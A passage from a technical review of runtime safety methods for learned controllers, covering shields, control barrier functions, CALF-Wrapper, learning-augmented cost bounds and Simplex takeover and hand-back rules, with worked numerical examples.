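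The guarantee now depends on the checker, which the proof assumes is correct. The proof therefore can't reveal a mistake in the checker, and the one in the paper's robot example has a mistake. It accepts a plan if the robots stay at least 1.7 units apart while the plan lasts and if the straight paths along which they coast afterwards do not cross. This means it can accept a plan that leaves two robots coasting in the same direction along parallel paths 1 unit apart, with the faster one behind. The faster robot then passes the other at a distance of 1 unit, which counts as a collision under the paper's definition. The reported runs had no collisions, and in the hardest one, with twelve robots, the smallest distance was 1.724. The mistake is easy to correct, because a simple formula gives the smallest future distance between two objects moving at constant speed in straight lines.

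### Shields from games and from probabilities

A shield can meet the recovery premise without a hand-written fallback, because the program that computes the shield also finds the recovery actions. To solve the game described earlier, Alshiekh and colleagues' program starts with all the states that meet the specification. It then removes every state in which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set at the next move, and repeats this until it finds no more states to remove. The states that are left form the winning region, which serves as S.

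A small version of the braking problem shows why the program has to repeat the removal. Suppose a car moves along a row of cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step before each move. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, the car can brake to 2 and end its move just short of the obstacle, so the first round keeps this state. But the car is then at speed 2 with no free cells ahead, and it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes to 1. The first round removes that second state, so the next round removes the original one. In the end, a car at speed 3 needs three free cells and a car at speed 2 needs one.

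Real cars move continuously rather than from cell to cell, so the game uses a simplified model with a finite number of states. Alshiekh and colleagues require this model to be conservative, meaning it must include everything the real system can do but may also include behaviour that never happens. The extra behaviour makes the shield stricter than necessary, but the proof fails only if the model omits something the real system can do.

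In many systems, no action is completely free of risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a program library that computes shields from a probability threshold δ. For each state s and action a, it calculates

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p_min(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and p_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from there. The shield permits the actions whose risk is at most δ.

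Suppose a robot stands next to a pool of lava. If it walks along the edge, it slips into the lava with probability 0.1 and otherwise reaches a tile from which the lowest achievable risk is 0.002. The risk of this action is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.1018. Stepping back leads to a tile with a risk of 0.004. With a threshold of δ = 0.01, the shield permits only the step back. With δ = 0.001, neither action passes, so the shield falls back on the least risky action available, which is again the step back, even though its risk of 0.004 exceeds the threshold.

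A threshold above zero also gives a weaker guarantee than the safe-set argument. The formula assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible after the present step, but the policy can take another permitted risk at the next one. If it repeatedly chooses an action that has a 1% chance of disaster and otherwise returns the system to a safe state, every choice passes a threshold of 0.01, but the probability of a disaster over 100 choices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With δ = 0, risk can't accumulate this way because every permitted action leads only to states from which a policy with no risk still exists. These states form a safe set, so the induction works again.

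Pranger and Könighofer's experiments fit this analysis. In a small grid world with slippery tiles beside lava, shielded agents trained with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 learned quickly but still fell in a small number of times. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another grid world, where the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, the program computed the shield for the opponent's worst behaviour, with a threshold of zero. The shielded agent consistently avoided capture. Each result is an average of only five training runs. The method also has to list every state of the model, which limits it to small problems.

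All these shields require a model, but engineers sometimes have only recorded data. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use observed transitions to estimate a safe set, meaning a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Their method fits the transition probabilities to the data and keeps only the states that meet this requirement under a pessimistic reading of the fit. With a chosen level of confidence, every state in the estimated set meets the requirement.

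This replaces the assumption of a known model with the assumption that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of features the engineer already knows. The guarantee also covers only N steps at a time. If ε is 0.05, the probability of staying inside for ten such periods in a row could be as low as 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The theorem applies only to a set that the engineer fixed before looking at the data. The proof doesn't cover a program that reuses the same data to search for the set and to update the shield during operation, so Hashimoto and colleagues call that version a practical template rather than a certified shield.

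### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions suit systems whose state and actions vary continuously. The engineer describes the safe set by a function h(x) that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. Hobbs and colleagues cite a classical result, Nagumo's theorem, which states that (under some technical conditions) a system stays in the set exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary, where h = 0. A filter that used only this condition would do nothing until the system reached the boundary and would then have to react instantly. A control barrier function adds a condition that also applies inside the set:

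dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where α is a positive constant chosen by the engineer. The rate dh/dt depends on the action, so the inequality rules some actions out. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to it, h may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. A system that always obeys the inequality satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

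The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the set has an available action that satisfies the inequality. This condition is another form of the recovery premise. At each step, a projection filter of the kind described earlier considers the actions that satisfy the inequality and selects the one closest to the policy's proposal.

For the braking car, a natural choice is h = d − v²/12, the gap d minus the distance the car needs to stop at 6 m/s². With acceleration a, the rate of change is dh/dt = −v(1 + a/6), so the inequality becomes

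a ≤ 6(α·h/v − 1).

Full braking makes dh/dt exactly zero, so it satisfies the inequality at every state in the set. At 20 m/s with a gap of 36.0 metres, h is about 2.7 metres. If α is 1 per second, the filter makes the car brake at 5.2 m/s² or more, and would allow it to accelerate at 2 m/s² only if the gap were at least 60 metres. If α is 10 per second, the filter allows acceleration of up to 2.04 m/s² at 36.0 metres, almost the same limit as in the step-by-step check. A small α makes the car slow down early and smoothly, while a large one lets the policy continue until the last moment.

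The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer runs it at intervals. In the example with α = 10, the car would accelerate at 2.04 m/s² for the whole 0.1 seconds and end up about 1.4 centimetres short of the distance it needs. A small margin fixes this. An inaccurate model is a more serious problem. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², h is wrong from the start and the inequality protects a set that isn't safe.

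Finding a suitable h is the hard part for complicated systems. If h doesn't account for the limits of the brakes or motors, the system can reach a state where no available action satisfies the inequality. Mehmood and colleagues raise this objection to methods that optimise at every step, and add that the solver may return a poor answer even when a good one exists. Black-box Simplex still has a stored plan in that situation, whereas a barrier filter needs a separate emergency action.

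### CALF-Wrapper, a guarantee of reaching the goal

A controller has to reach its goal as well as stay within limits. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, describe a way for a learned policy to inherit from its fallback the property of reaching a goal and staying there. Their CALF-Wrapper (short for "critic as Lyapunov function") uses the critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate the future return from each state. The fallback acts unless the critic's estimate reaches a new high or a random draw favours the policy.

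```
value = critic(x)
if x is in the goal set:
    return expert(x)
if value >= best + margin:
    best = value
    return policy(x)
if random() < trust * decay^t:
    return policy(x)
return expert(x)
```

Here `best` starts as the critic's estimate for the first state, `margin` is a positive constant, `random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, and `t` counts the time steps. Since `decay` is below 1, random choices of the policy become rarer over time.

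The main theorem assumes that the critic's estimates have an upper limit, which the program can enforce by capping them. It also assumes that the fallback brings the system to the goal in the long run, from every starting state, with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If both hold, the combined controller also reaches the goal in the long run with at least the same probability.

The proof depends on the policy acting only a finite number of times. Each time the critic's estimate reaches a new high, `best` rises by at least the margin, and because the estimates have an upper limit, this can happen only finitely many times. The probabilities of the random choices of the policy have a finite sum, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many of those too. With `trust` at 1 and `decay` at 0.95, their expected number is 20. After the policy's last action, the fallback stays in control and,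 by assumption, reaches the goal from wherever the policy left the system.

This proof doesn't require an accurate critic, and the wrapper needs no model of the system, but the fallback has to work from every state, which is a very strong assumption. In the safe-set argument, the fallback has to work only inside S, because the check keeps the system there. CALF-Wrapper has no such check. Its assumption is reasonable for a pendulum, which a controller can always swing up again, but not for a car that may already have hit a wall.

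Malaniya and colleagues state that the method neither detects nor prevents constraint violations. In one of their test tasks, for example, an underwater vehicle has to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. Entering the zone lowers the reward, but a vehicle that goes through it and then reaches the opening still counts as a success.

The experiments covered four simulated tasks, with 100 trials for each setting. The table shows the average return (higher is better) and, in brackets, the share of trials that ended in the goal set. The wrapper used Guarded, the setting that Malaniya and colleagues recommend, which randomly assigns about 10% of the steps to the policy.

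| Task and policy | Fallback alone | Policy alone | CALF-Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, well-trained policy | −373 (100%) | −341 (77%) | −203 (100%) |
| Cart and pole, well-trained policy | −763 (100%) | −625 (92%) | −481 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, well-trained policy | −660 (100%) | −539 (100%) | −498 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, poorly trained policy | −660 (100%) | −5,824 (5%) | −1,889 (100%) |

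With a well-trained policy, the combination had a higher average return than either of its parts on these three tasks, although its advantage over the policy alone on the cart and pole was not statistically significant. With a poorly trained policy, the underwater vehicle still reached the goal every time, but its return was far below that of the fallback alone. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not limit how much the policy can lower the return before the system reaches the goal.

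The theorem also does not bound the time taken to reach the goal. In the fourth task, a mobile robot can collect a moving treasure before it drives to its goal. When the policy was given at least 70% of the steps on average, the robot ended only 6% of its trials in the goal set, because the fallback took over too late in the 1,000-step episodes. The average return was 34.0, slightly above the 33.3 of the recommended setting, which reached the goal every time, so the return alone would not have revealed the problem. Malaniya and colleagues prove a second theorem that bounds the time to reach the neighbourhood of the goal, but it requires knowing how fast the fallback approaches the goal, and they did not calculate the bounds for their experiments.

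They also added random noise to the critic, using the strictest setting, in which the policy acts only when the critic's estimate reaches a new high. The system reached the goal in every trial, even with noise 200 times as large as the margin. The return fell only at that highest noise level, where the treasure robot's average dropped from 23.4 to −22.3. This agrees with the proof, which does not depend on the critic's accuracy.

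### When the rule is an unproved heuristic

If the fallback is a heuristic that hasn't been proved safe, the induction can't begin because the recovery premise is missing. The takeover rule then ensures only that the heuristic has control when the policy looks dangerous, and we need experiments to find out whether that helps.

With a trusted model, the controller can check a proposed plan before acting on it. Black-box Simplex therefore needs no proof about its backup planner, which can be a heuristic. The method still requires a permanently safe plan to start with and a state in which the system can remain indefinitely. A car can park, and an aircraft can circle until its fuel runs low. A power grid has no such state, because customers keep drawing power and demand keeps changing. A simulator can still give a useful guarantee that a switching action causes no overload, but only for the next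 hour, under the forecast demand and a given list of possible faults.

Without a trusted model, an engineer can still say that the combination is safe if the heuristic keeps the system within its limits from any state in a certain set, and the takeover rule acts before the system leaves that set. The tests then have to check these two conditions. A single failure from inside the set disproves the first condition, but it remains unproved however many tests succeed.

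Tests can, however, give an upper bound on how often the heuristic is likely to fail. If it succeeds in all of 100 independent trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3%, but only under conditions like those in the trials. The same caution applies to thresholds that engineers tune by experiment, such as a line loading of 0.95. Zheng and colleagues recommend tuning a threshold this way when a formal model can't supply it, but they warn that tuning doesn't provide a formal guarantee.

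## Bounding how much worse than the expert the combination can do

A hybrid controller can meet a formal guarantee and still perform badly. CALF-Wrapper's underwater vehicle, for example, always reached its goal, but with a poorly trained policy it did far worse than the fallback alone. Researchers who study learning-augmented algorithms try to limit such losses by treating the learned component's output as untrusted advice and proving a bound on the total cost of a controller that uses it.

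The bound compares the controller's total cost, ALG, with OPT, the lowest cost possible for a controller that knows every future disturbance. The competitive ratio is the smallest number C for which ALG ≤ C·OPT, whatever disturbances occur. Consistency is this ratio when the advice is perfect, and robustness is this ratio however bad the advice is. A controller that is 1.1-consistent and 4-robust has a total cost at most 10% above OPT with perfect advice, and at most four times OPT with any advice.

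Learned advice is rarely perfect, so some researchers compare the algorithm with the advice instead of with the optimum. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026), a paper on buying energy, calls an algorithm (1 + ε)-consistent if it costs at most 1 + ε times as much as following the advice. If the advice costs 10% more than the optimum and ε is 0.05, the algorithm costs at most 1.05 × 1.10 = 1.155 times the optimum.

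Robustness compares the combination's cost with the optimum, not with the expert's cost. Suppose the expert has a competitive ratio of 3 and the combination is 3.5-robust. On a day when the expert would cost only 1.2 times the optimum, the combination could cost 3.5 times the optimum, nearly three times as much as the expert. The guarantee limits how much worse the worst-case ratio gets, but it doesn't keep the combination's cost close to the expert's on a particular day.

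### Why better consistency costs robustness

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) studies this trade-off in a standard puzzle. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, and doesn't know how long the season will last. If she rents for 99 days and buys on day 100, she never pays more than 1.99 times the least she could have paid had she known the season's length.

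Suppose a program forecasts a season of 200 days and the skier wants to be 1.2-consistent. If the forecast is right, the best choice is to buy at once for $100, so she may spend at most $120 and has to buy by day 21. But if she buys on day 21 and the season ends that day, she has spent $120 when renting would have cost $21, a ratio of 5.7. Buying earlier makes the worst case worse. In general, a deterministic strategy that is (1 + c)-consistent can't have a robustness much below 1 + 1/c when skis cost many times the daily rent. Choosing the day at random reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it. By Wei and Zhang's formula, a randomized 6-robust strategy can have an average consistency of about 1.09 instead of 1.2.

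Unlike the skier, who makes one irreversible purchase, a controller acts many times and can learn from early errors. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that follows forecasts until their accumulated error passes a threshold, then ignores them permanently. With a low enough threshold, it is 1-consistent and, over a long run, as robust as the best controller that uses no forecasts.

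The proof behind this apparent escape from the trade-off needs a threshold so low that almost any error ends the use of the forecasts, which makes a forecast that is 1% off nearly worthless. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) notes that, more generally, even the best possible pair of consistency and robustness values may leave performance at small errors uncontrolled. A bound that depends on the size of the error is therefore more useful. The survey adds that such a bound isn't automatically a robustness guarantee, since it may keep growing with the error.

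### Scaling the trust in a forecast

Li and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for linear quadratic control. In this setting, the next state is a linear function of the present state, the action and the disturbance, and the cost is a sum of squares. As an illustration, take a boat that is x metres off its course. In each step the controller moves it sideways by u metres and the current pushes it by w metres, so

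x′ = x + u + w, with a cost of x² + 2u² per step.

If the controller knew all future currents, its best action would be

u = −½x − ½(w₀ + ½w₁ + ¼w₂ + …),

where w₀ is the push in the present step, w₁ the push in the next one, and so on. The first part corrects the present position and needs no forecast. It serves as the expert. The second part prepares for the currents to come. In what Li and colleagues call λ-confident control, the controller puts the forecasts ŵ in place of the real currents and multiplies the second part by a number λ between 0 and 1:

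u = −½x − λ·½(ŵ₀ + ½ŵ₁ + ¼ŵ₂ + …).

With λ = 0 the expert acts alone, and with λ = 1 the controller trusts the forecasts completely.

For this boat, the extra cost of wrong actions, ALG − OPT, is exactly the sum of 4δ² over all steps, where δ is the difference between the action the controller takes and the action the formula would give from the same state with the real currents. If the current is a steady 1 metre per step, the optimal controller keeps the boat on course at a cost of 2 per step. With a constant forecast ŵ, δ is 1 − λŵ, so over a long voyage the cost ratio is 1 + 2(1 − λŵ)².

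| Trust λ | Correct forecast (ŵ = 1) | Reversed forecast (ŵ = −1) | Wild forecast (ŵ = −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 73 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 243 |

The expert's ratio is 3 here and no higher for any other sequence of currents. Giving the forecast half trust lowers the ratio to 1.5 when the forecast is right and raises it to 5.5 when the forecast has the wrong sign. An engineer can limit the extra cost per step by capping the forecasts at the strongest plausible current. The cap doesn't limit the ratio, because OPT is close to zero in calm water and even a little wasted effort is a large multiple of it.

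The general theorem has the same structure:

competitive ratio ≤ 1 + 2‖H‖ · min{ λ²ε/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C, 1/C + λ²W/OPT }.

Here ‖H‖ and C are constants that depend on the system and the cost function, ε is a weighted sum of squared forecast errors, and W is the same kind of sum for the forecasts themselves. In the first expression, λ²ε/OPT is the loss from trusting a wrong forecast and (1 − λ)²/C is the loss from ignoring a good one. The second expression doesn't contain ε, so it holds for any forecast, but it is only useful if the forecasts are not too large compared with OPT.

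### Averaging two stabilising controllers can make the system unstable

Changing λ can't destabilise the boat, because the correction for its position, −½x, stays the same. But when the learned component is a policy that maps states directly to actions, blending it with an expert also changes how the controller reacts to the state. A controller is stabilising if it brings the state back to its target, here zero, in the long run. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that a blend of two stabilising controllers can be unstable.

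A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a system has two quantities, p and q, and two controllers with these effects:

- Controller 1: p′ = 0.5p + 2q and q′ = 0.5q
- Controller 2: p′ = 0.5p and q′ = 2p + 0.5q

Under controller 1, q halves at every step, so its influence on p fades and both go to zero. Controller 2 does the same with the roles reversed. If the system is linear, averaging their actions gives p′ = 0.5p + q and q′ = p + 0.5q. Each quantity now adds to the other, so starting from p = q = 1, both grow by 50% per step and are about 58 times as large after ten steps.

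The theorem covers linear systems with at least two state variables in which the actions can move the state in every direction. For almost any linear expert and any fixed weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second stabilising controller that makes the blend unstable. An exception is an expert that shrinks the whole state by the same factor at each step. In one construction in the proof, the second controller on its own returns every state to zero within two steps, yet the blend diverges. Many pairs of controllers produce a stable blend, but an engineer who can't analyse the neural network can't rule out an unstable one.

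As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose a confidence that starts at 1 and drops by at least a fixed amount at each step until it reaches zero or the system reaches its target. If the confidence reaches zero first, the expert has sole control from then on. Like CALF-Wrapper, the method gets its guarantee from limiting how long the policy can act. The expert is a controller designed for a linear approximation of the system, and the proof requires the real system to deviate only slightly from this approximation.

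The state then shrinks exponentially in the long run, but the policy can first drive it far from the target. If the state doubles at each of ten steps before the expert takes over, the expert starts about 1,000 times further away. A bound on cost also requires the policy's actions to be close to optimal. With a bad policy, the theorem guarantees stability but no competitive ratio, unlike the result for linear quadratic control.

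In a test with data from a real car park, Li and colleagues trained a policy for charging electric vehicles on records from May to August 2019. They compared it with the adaptive combination before, during and after the first wave of COVID-19, which altered people's charging times.

| Period | Policy alone | Adaptive combination | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1,602 | 1,489 | −7% |
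| February–May 2020 | 766 | 840 | +10% |
| May–August 2021 | 1,540 | 1,951 | +27% |

The figures are average total rewards, so higher is better. The combination lost some reward under familiar conditions and gained more when behaviour changed. However, the comparison leaves out the expert on its own, so it doesn't show whether the expert would have done just as well without blending. Li and colleagues note that the charging system may violate one of the theorem's assumptions, so the guarantee may not cover this test.

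### Advice that includes value estimates

If the learned component supplies only an action, the controller has little basis for judging that advice. In *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) consider a learned component that also supplies a value estimate Q(x, u), here a forecast of the remaining cost instead of the return. They work with Markov decision processes, a general model in which the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. Their ratio compares expected costs, which are averages over that chance.

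Their algorithm, PROP, lets the executed action differ from the expert's by at most a distance R, and picks the action within that range that is closest to the learned one. If the advice consists only of actions, R is a fixed fraction λ of the distance between the two proposals, which gives the same blending as before. A larger λ improves consistency but worsens robustness, and Li and colleagues prove that no choice of λ avoids this tradeoff. Their proof covers only this procedure, so another way of using action-only advice might do better.

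With value estimates, PROP can check the advice against what happens. Suppose the estimate of the remaining cost is 50. The next step costs 5, and the estimate for the new state is 52. The total is now 57, or 7 more than the original estimate. This difference is called the temporal-difference error, and PROP adds it up over time:

R = max(0, distance between the two actions − k · sum of the errors so far),

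where k is a positive constant. If the actions are 2 units apart and k is 0.1, an accumulated error of 7 reduces R from 2 to 1.3. At an accumulated error of 20, R is zero and the controller executes the expert's action.

With a suitable k, this version is 1-consistent, and its robustness exceeds the expert's ratio by an amount that goes to zero as the run gets longer. The advice can still cause losses before the errors add up, but over a long run these losses become small compared with the total cost.

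The proof assumes that the expert recovers from disturbances, meaning that the effects of one bad action on later states fade and add up to a bounded total. A thermostat brings a room back to temperature after someone opens a window, but a power grid does not recover this way from a blackout. The theorem therefore covers only systems in which mistakes are temporary, and preventing irreversible mistakes requires another method.

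### Learning the confidence during operation

The best λ depends on the quality of the forecasts, which the engineer usually doesn't know in advance. The 2021 work on linear quadratic control therefore includes a version that tunes λ automatically. At each step, it calculates which fixed λ would have given the lowest excess cost so far and uses that value next. If the forecasts for the boat are always twice the real current, the calculation gives λ = 0.5, which removes the error. If they always have the wrong sign, λ should go to zero.

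Li and colleagues prove that the main part of the resulting bound levels off as the forecast error grows:

1 + 2‖H‖ · ε/(OPT + Cε) + a term for variation.

The last term is large when the disturbances or forecasts change a lot over time, because past accuracy is then a poor guide to future accuracy. In simulations of a robot following a path and of electric-vehicle charging, the self-tuning controller performed nearly as well as the best fixed λ for each error level.

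*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) removes the variation term and extends the method to nonlinear systems with constraints. The controller uses model predictive control, so at each step it plans k steps ahead, executes the first action and then plans again. It plans with a weighted average of learned forecasts and nominal values, such as "no disturbance". The accuracy of a k-step forecast is only known k steps later, so the controller adjusts the weight λ with a delay, moving it in the direction that would have reduced the earlier error.

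The bound grows with a quantity that has three parts. The first comes from planning only k steps ahead, and the second from the time needed to learn λ. The third is ab/(a + b), where a is the total squared error of the learned forecasts and b is that of the nominal values. This term is 0.99 when either error is 1 and the other is 100, so it depends mostly on the better source. When both sources err in the same direction, the term needs an extra factor of up to 2, which the paper omits. For the ratio to approach 1 with perfect forecasts, OPT must grow in proportion to the length of the run, and k must grow slowly with that length.

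For linear quadratic control, Li also gives a lower bound that matches the upper bound up to constant factors. Li states it for every policy, but the proof starts from the cost of a controller with a fixed λ, so it does not cover other controllers.

In one experiment, a simulated robot followed a looping path for 200 steps. During the middle third, Li added large errors to the forecasts in two of every five steps. Ordinary model predictive control, which relied fully on the forecasts, became unstable. Li's controller reduced λ to nearly zero and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested. The attack may have been unusually easy to learn, because it repeated every five steps and the controller updated each λ from its value and the forecast error five steps earlier. Every update therefore used evidence from the same point in the attack cycle, which an irregular attack would not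 allow.

An engineer can fix the desired consistency and choose the most cautious action that respects it, without estimating how good the advice is. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026) takes this approach. At each step, the program simulates a robust algorithm and the advice, and gives the robust algorithm as much weight as it can without breaking the consistency limit. The calculation accounts for what the battery could still earn by following the advice with its remaining capacity. If the program has already used more of the battery than the advice would have, the limit becomes stricter.

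### Why a bound on cost does not keep the boat off the rocks

Suppose a rock lies 2.5 metres from the boat's course, on the side the current pushes towards. With the expert alone, the steady current of the earlier example holds the boat 2 metres off course, so it misses the rock. With λ = 0.5 and a reversed forecast, the boat drifts 3 metres off course and hits it. The cost ratio is still 5.5, as the formula predicts, because the formula has no term for the rock.

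Even a cost ratio close to 1 doesn't rule out a large accident. Over 10,000 steps the optimal cost is about 20,000, so a controller within 1% of it can add 200. A single wrong action that throws the boat 7 metres off course adds only 4 × 7² = 196. Longer voyages have a higher optimal cost, so the same percentage allows a larger accident.

Adding a huge penalty for hitting the rock would make the cost reflect the danger, but the proofs would no longer apply as they stand. Li and colleagues' formula for the boat requires a quadratic cost, and PROP requires a cost that changes gradually with the state and action. A sudden jump at the rock's edge violates both conditions.

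Li's 2025 method enforces hard constraints through an assumed safe set, not through the competitive ratio. The assumption is stronger than the usual one because it requires that any action which keeps the system in the set under one possible disturbance also does so under all the others. If the disturbance adds to the state, an action that takes the system exactly to the edge of the set under one disturbance takes it over the edge under a slightly stronger one. The simulated robot arm in Li's experiments has an additive disturbance and a limit of 0.2 on its state, so it doesn't satisfy the assumption.

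An engineer who wants both kinds of guarantee can place an action filter after the confidence-weighted controller. The safe-set argument then applies unchanged, but the cost bound doesn't automatically hold, because the filter changes some of the actions the proof relies on. The ideal controller in the comparison must also obey the constraints, or the ratio will include the unavoidable increase in control cost from staying safe, which the advice didn't cause.

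## Deciding when the rule takes over and when it hands back

The safety proof for switching determines the latest moment at which the fallback can safely take over. It leaves open how much earlier the takeover should happen and when the fallback should return control.

### What triggers a takeover

The simplest trigger compares a measurement with a fixed threshold. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, derived such a threshold for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. Their fallback is pure pursuit, a classical method that steers towards a point on the path a fixed distance ahead. They ran about 1.2 million simulations to find the starting positions and headings from which the fallback always returned the robot to the path. From these states, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres on the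 way back. It can move 0.05 metres in one control step, so they subtracted this and set the limit at 0.631 metres. The trigger also uses the heading, so the fallback can take over when the robot is near the path but pointing sharply away from it.

With a badly trained policy on a track with sharp corners, the robot still strayed 0.936 metres because the simulations had not covered such corners. It stayed within 1 metre only because the calculated limit left a margin.

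A threshold can also change with the situation. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a margin suited to light traffic may be unsafe in dense traffic. The proposed rule estimates a safety cost for each action from the distance to other vehicles, and allows the action only if this cost is at most

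τ = g · (remaining safety budget) / (remaining steps),

where g is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. In four simulated driving tasks, the rule reduced the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007. The comparison was with the same policy without any filter, so it doesn't show that an adaptive threshold works better than a fixed one.

While the rule is working, its formula makes it looser as the budget runs down, although Tomashevskiy writes that it becomes stricter. No step may use more than an equal share of what is left, so the share for later steps can't shrink. With g = 1 and a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. After 50 steps that use 0.02 each, it rises to 9/50 = 0.18. The rule can become stricter only through the traffic factor or if the fallback itself exceeds the limit.

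A forecast can trigger a takeover before any measurement looks dangerous, but it has to simulate the fallback controller rather than the learned policy. Some rules simulate the policy for a short time and switch if they predict a collision. With a one-second forecast of this kind, a car travelling at 20 m/s detects an obstacle at 20 metres, but it needs 33 metres to stop. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-state example in which the policy enters a state that is still safe but from which both controllers lead to a crash. A longer forecast doesn't solve the problem in general, because the path to the crash can be longer too. The recoverability checks described earlier avoid it by testing the fallback.

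High model uncertainty can also trigger a takeover. Engineers can measure it by the disagreement among several networks, as in Berthelot and colleagues' value estimates. Suppose five networks forecast the loading of a power line. On an ordinary day, they predict 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. After an unusual storm, they predict 0.72, 0.81, 0.90, 0.98 and 1.09. The average is 0.90 both times, but the rule would trigger the fallback only after the storm, when the forecasts are far apart. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction, in which case the fallback is not triggered. Some takeovers will be unnecessary, because an unfamiliar state may be harmless.

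### What an early or a late takeover costs

Jäger and colleagues' 2025 experiments show that a cautious rule can cancel the benefit of a learned policy. The table gives their results from 30 runs per controller on a simulated square track. Regulated pure pursuit is an existing refinement of the fallback method that adapts speed and lookahead distance.

| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Largest deviation (m) |
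|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Fallback alone | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Policy with fallback | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| Regulated pure pursuit | 0.949 | 0.734 |

The hybrid stayed within the 1-metre limit, unlike the policy alone, but it was hardly faster than the fallback alone. Regulated pure pursuit also stayed within the limit and was nearly twice as fast. Jäger and colleagues attribute the hybrid's low speed partly to the hand-back rule, which kept the fallback in control for at least 12.45 seconds after each takeover. On a gently curving track, where the policy rarely needed help, the hybrid matched the policy's speed.

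The same group found the opposite error when it tested a newer design on a physical robot. In Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the takeover rule checks whether the robot could recover from the state predicted a short time ahead. The experimenters introduced faults into the main controller while the robot drove in circles, again with a limit of 1 metre.

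| Look-ahead | Largest deviation in any test (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 |
| 0.50 s | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 |

A look-ahead of one step had been enough in 4,000 idealised simulations, where the robot moved exactly as the model predicted. The real robot deviated from those predictions, so by the time the rule detected the danger, the fallback could no longer keep the robot within the limit. A longer look-ahead compensates for the model's errors by making every takeover earlier. The group chose 0.75 seconds by experiment, so the proof for the simplified model doesn't establish that this is always enough.

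### Rapid switching and how to prevent it

If the fallback hands back control as soon as the takeover condition clears, the policy may immediately repeat the action that caused the takeover. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, known as chatter, can wear out actuators, interrupt onboard equipment and make a ride unpleasant for passengers. They call a fallback latched if it keeps control until a separate release condition holds.

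In the following invented example, a faulty policy moves a robot 4 centimetres further from its path at each step, and the fallback moves it 6 centimetres closer. The fallback takes over when the robot is 60 centimetres from its path. Each entry gives the deviation in centimetres and the controller that acts next, P for the policy or F for the fallback.

| Step | Hand back below 60 | Hand back at 30 or less | Hand back below 60, after at least 4 steps |
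|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 P | 56 P | 56 P |
| 1 | 60 F | 60 F | 60 F |
| 2 | 54 P | 54 F | 54 F |
| 3 | 58 P | 48 F | 48 F |
| 4 | 62 F | 42 F | 42 F |
| 5 | 56 P | 36 F | 36 P |
| 6 | 60 F | 30 P | 40 P |
| 7 | 54 P | 34 P | 44 P |
| 8 | 58 P | 38 P | 48 P |
| 9 | 62 F | 42 P | 52 P |
| 10 | 56 P | 46 P | 56 P |

With a single threshold, control switches between the policy and the fallback eight times in ten steps. Separate entry and exit thresholds (hysteresis) reduce this to two switches, as does a minimum dwell time of four steps. In this example, the policy acts in 60% of the steps in the long run under all three rules, because two steps of the fallback undo three steps of the policy. The average deviation falls from 58 centimetres to 44 with separate thresholds and 48 with the dwell time. If the policy's fault lasted only a moment, however, both remedies would keep the fallback in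 control after the policy had recovered.

A fixed dwell time has to be long enough for the slowest recovery, so it keeps the fallback in control even when the robot is back on its path after two seconds. An exit threshold responds to the robot's actual state, but the fallback must be able to bring the robot within that threshold. Engineers should apply a minimum dwell time only to the fallback, because a guaranteed minimum time for the policy would prevent the rule from intervening if a new danger arose during that time. Blending the two controllers gradually near the boundary would also avoid abrupt switches, but a blend of two stabilising controllers can be unstable.

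### Returning control to a retrained policy

In early versions of Simplex, the main controller stayed off after a takeover until somebody re-enabled it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control automatically and uses the interruption to retrain the policy.

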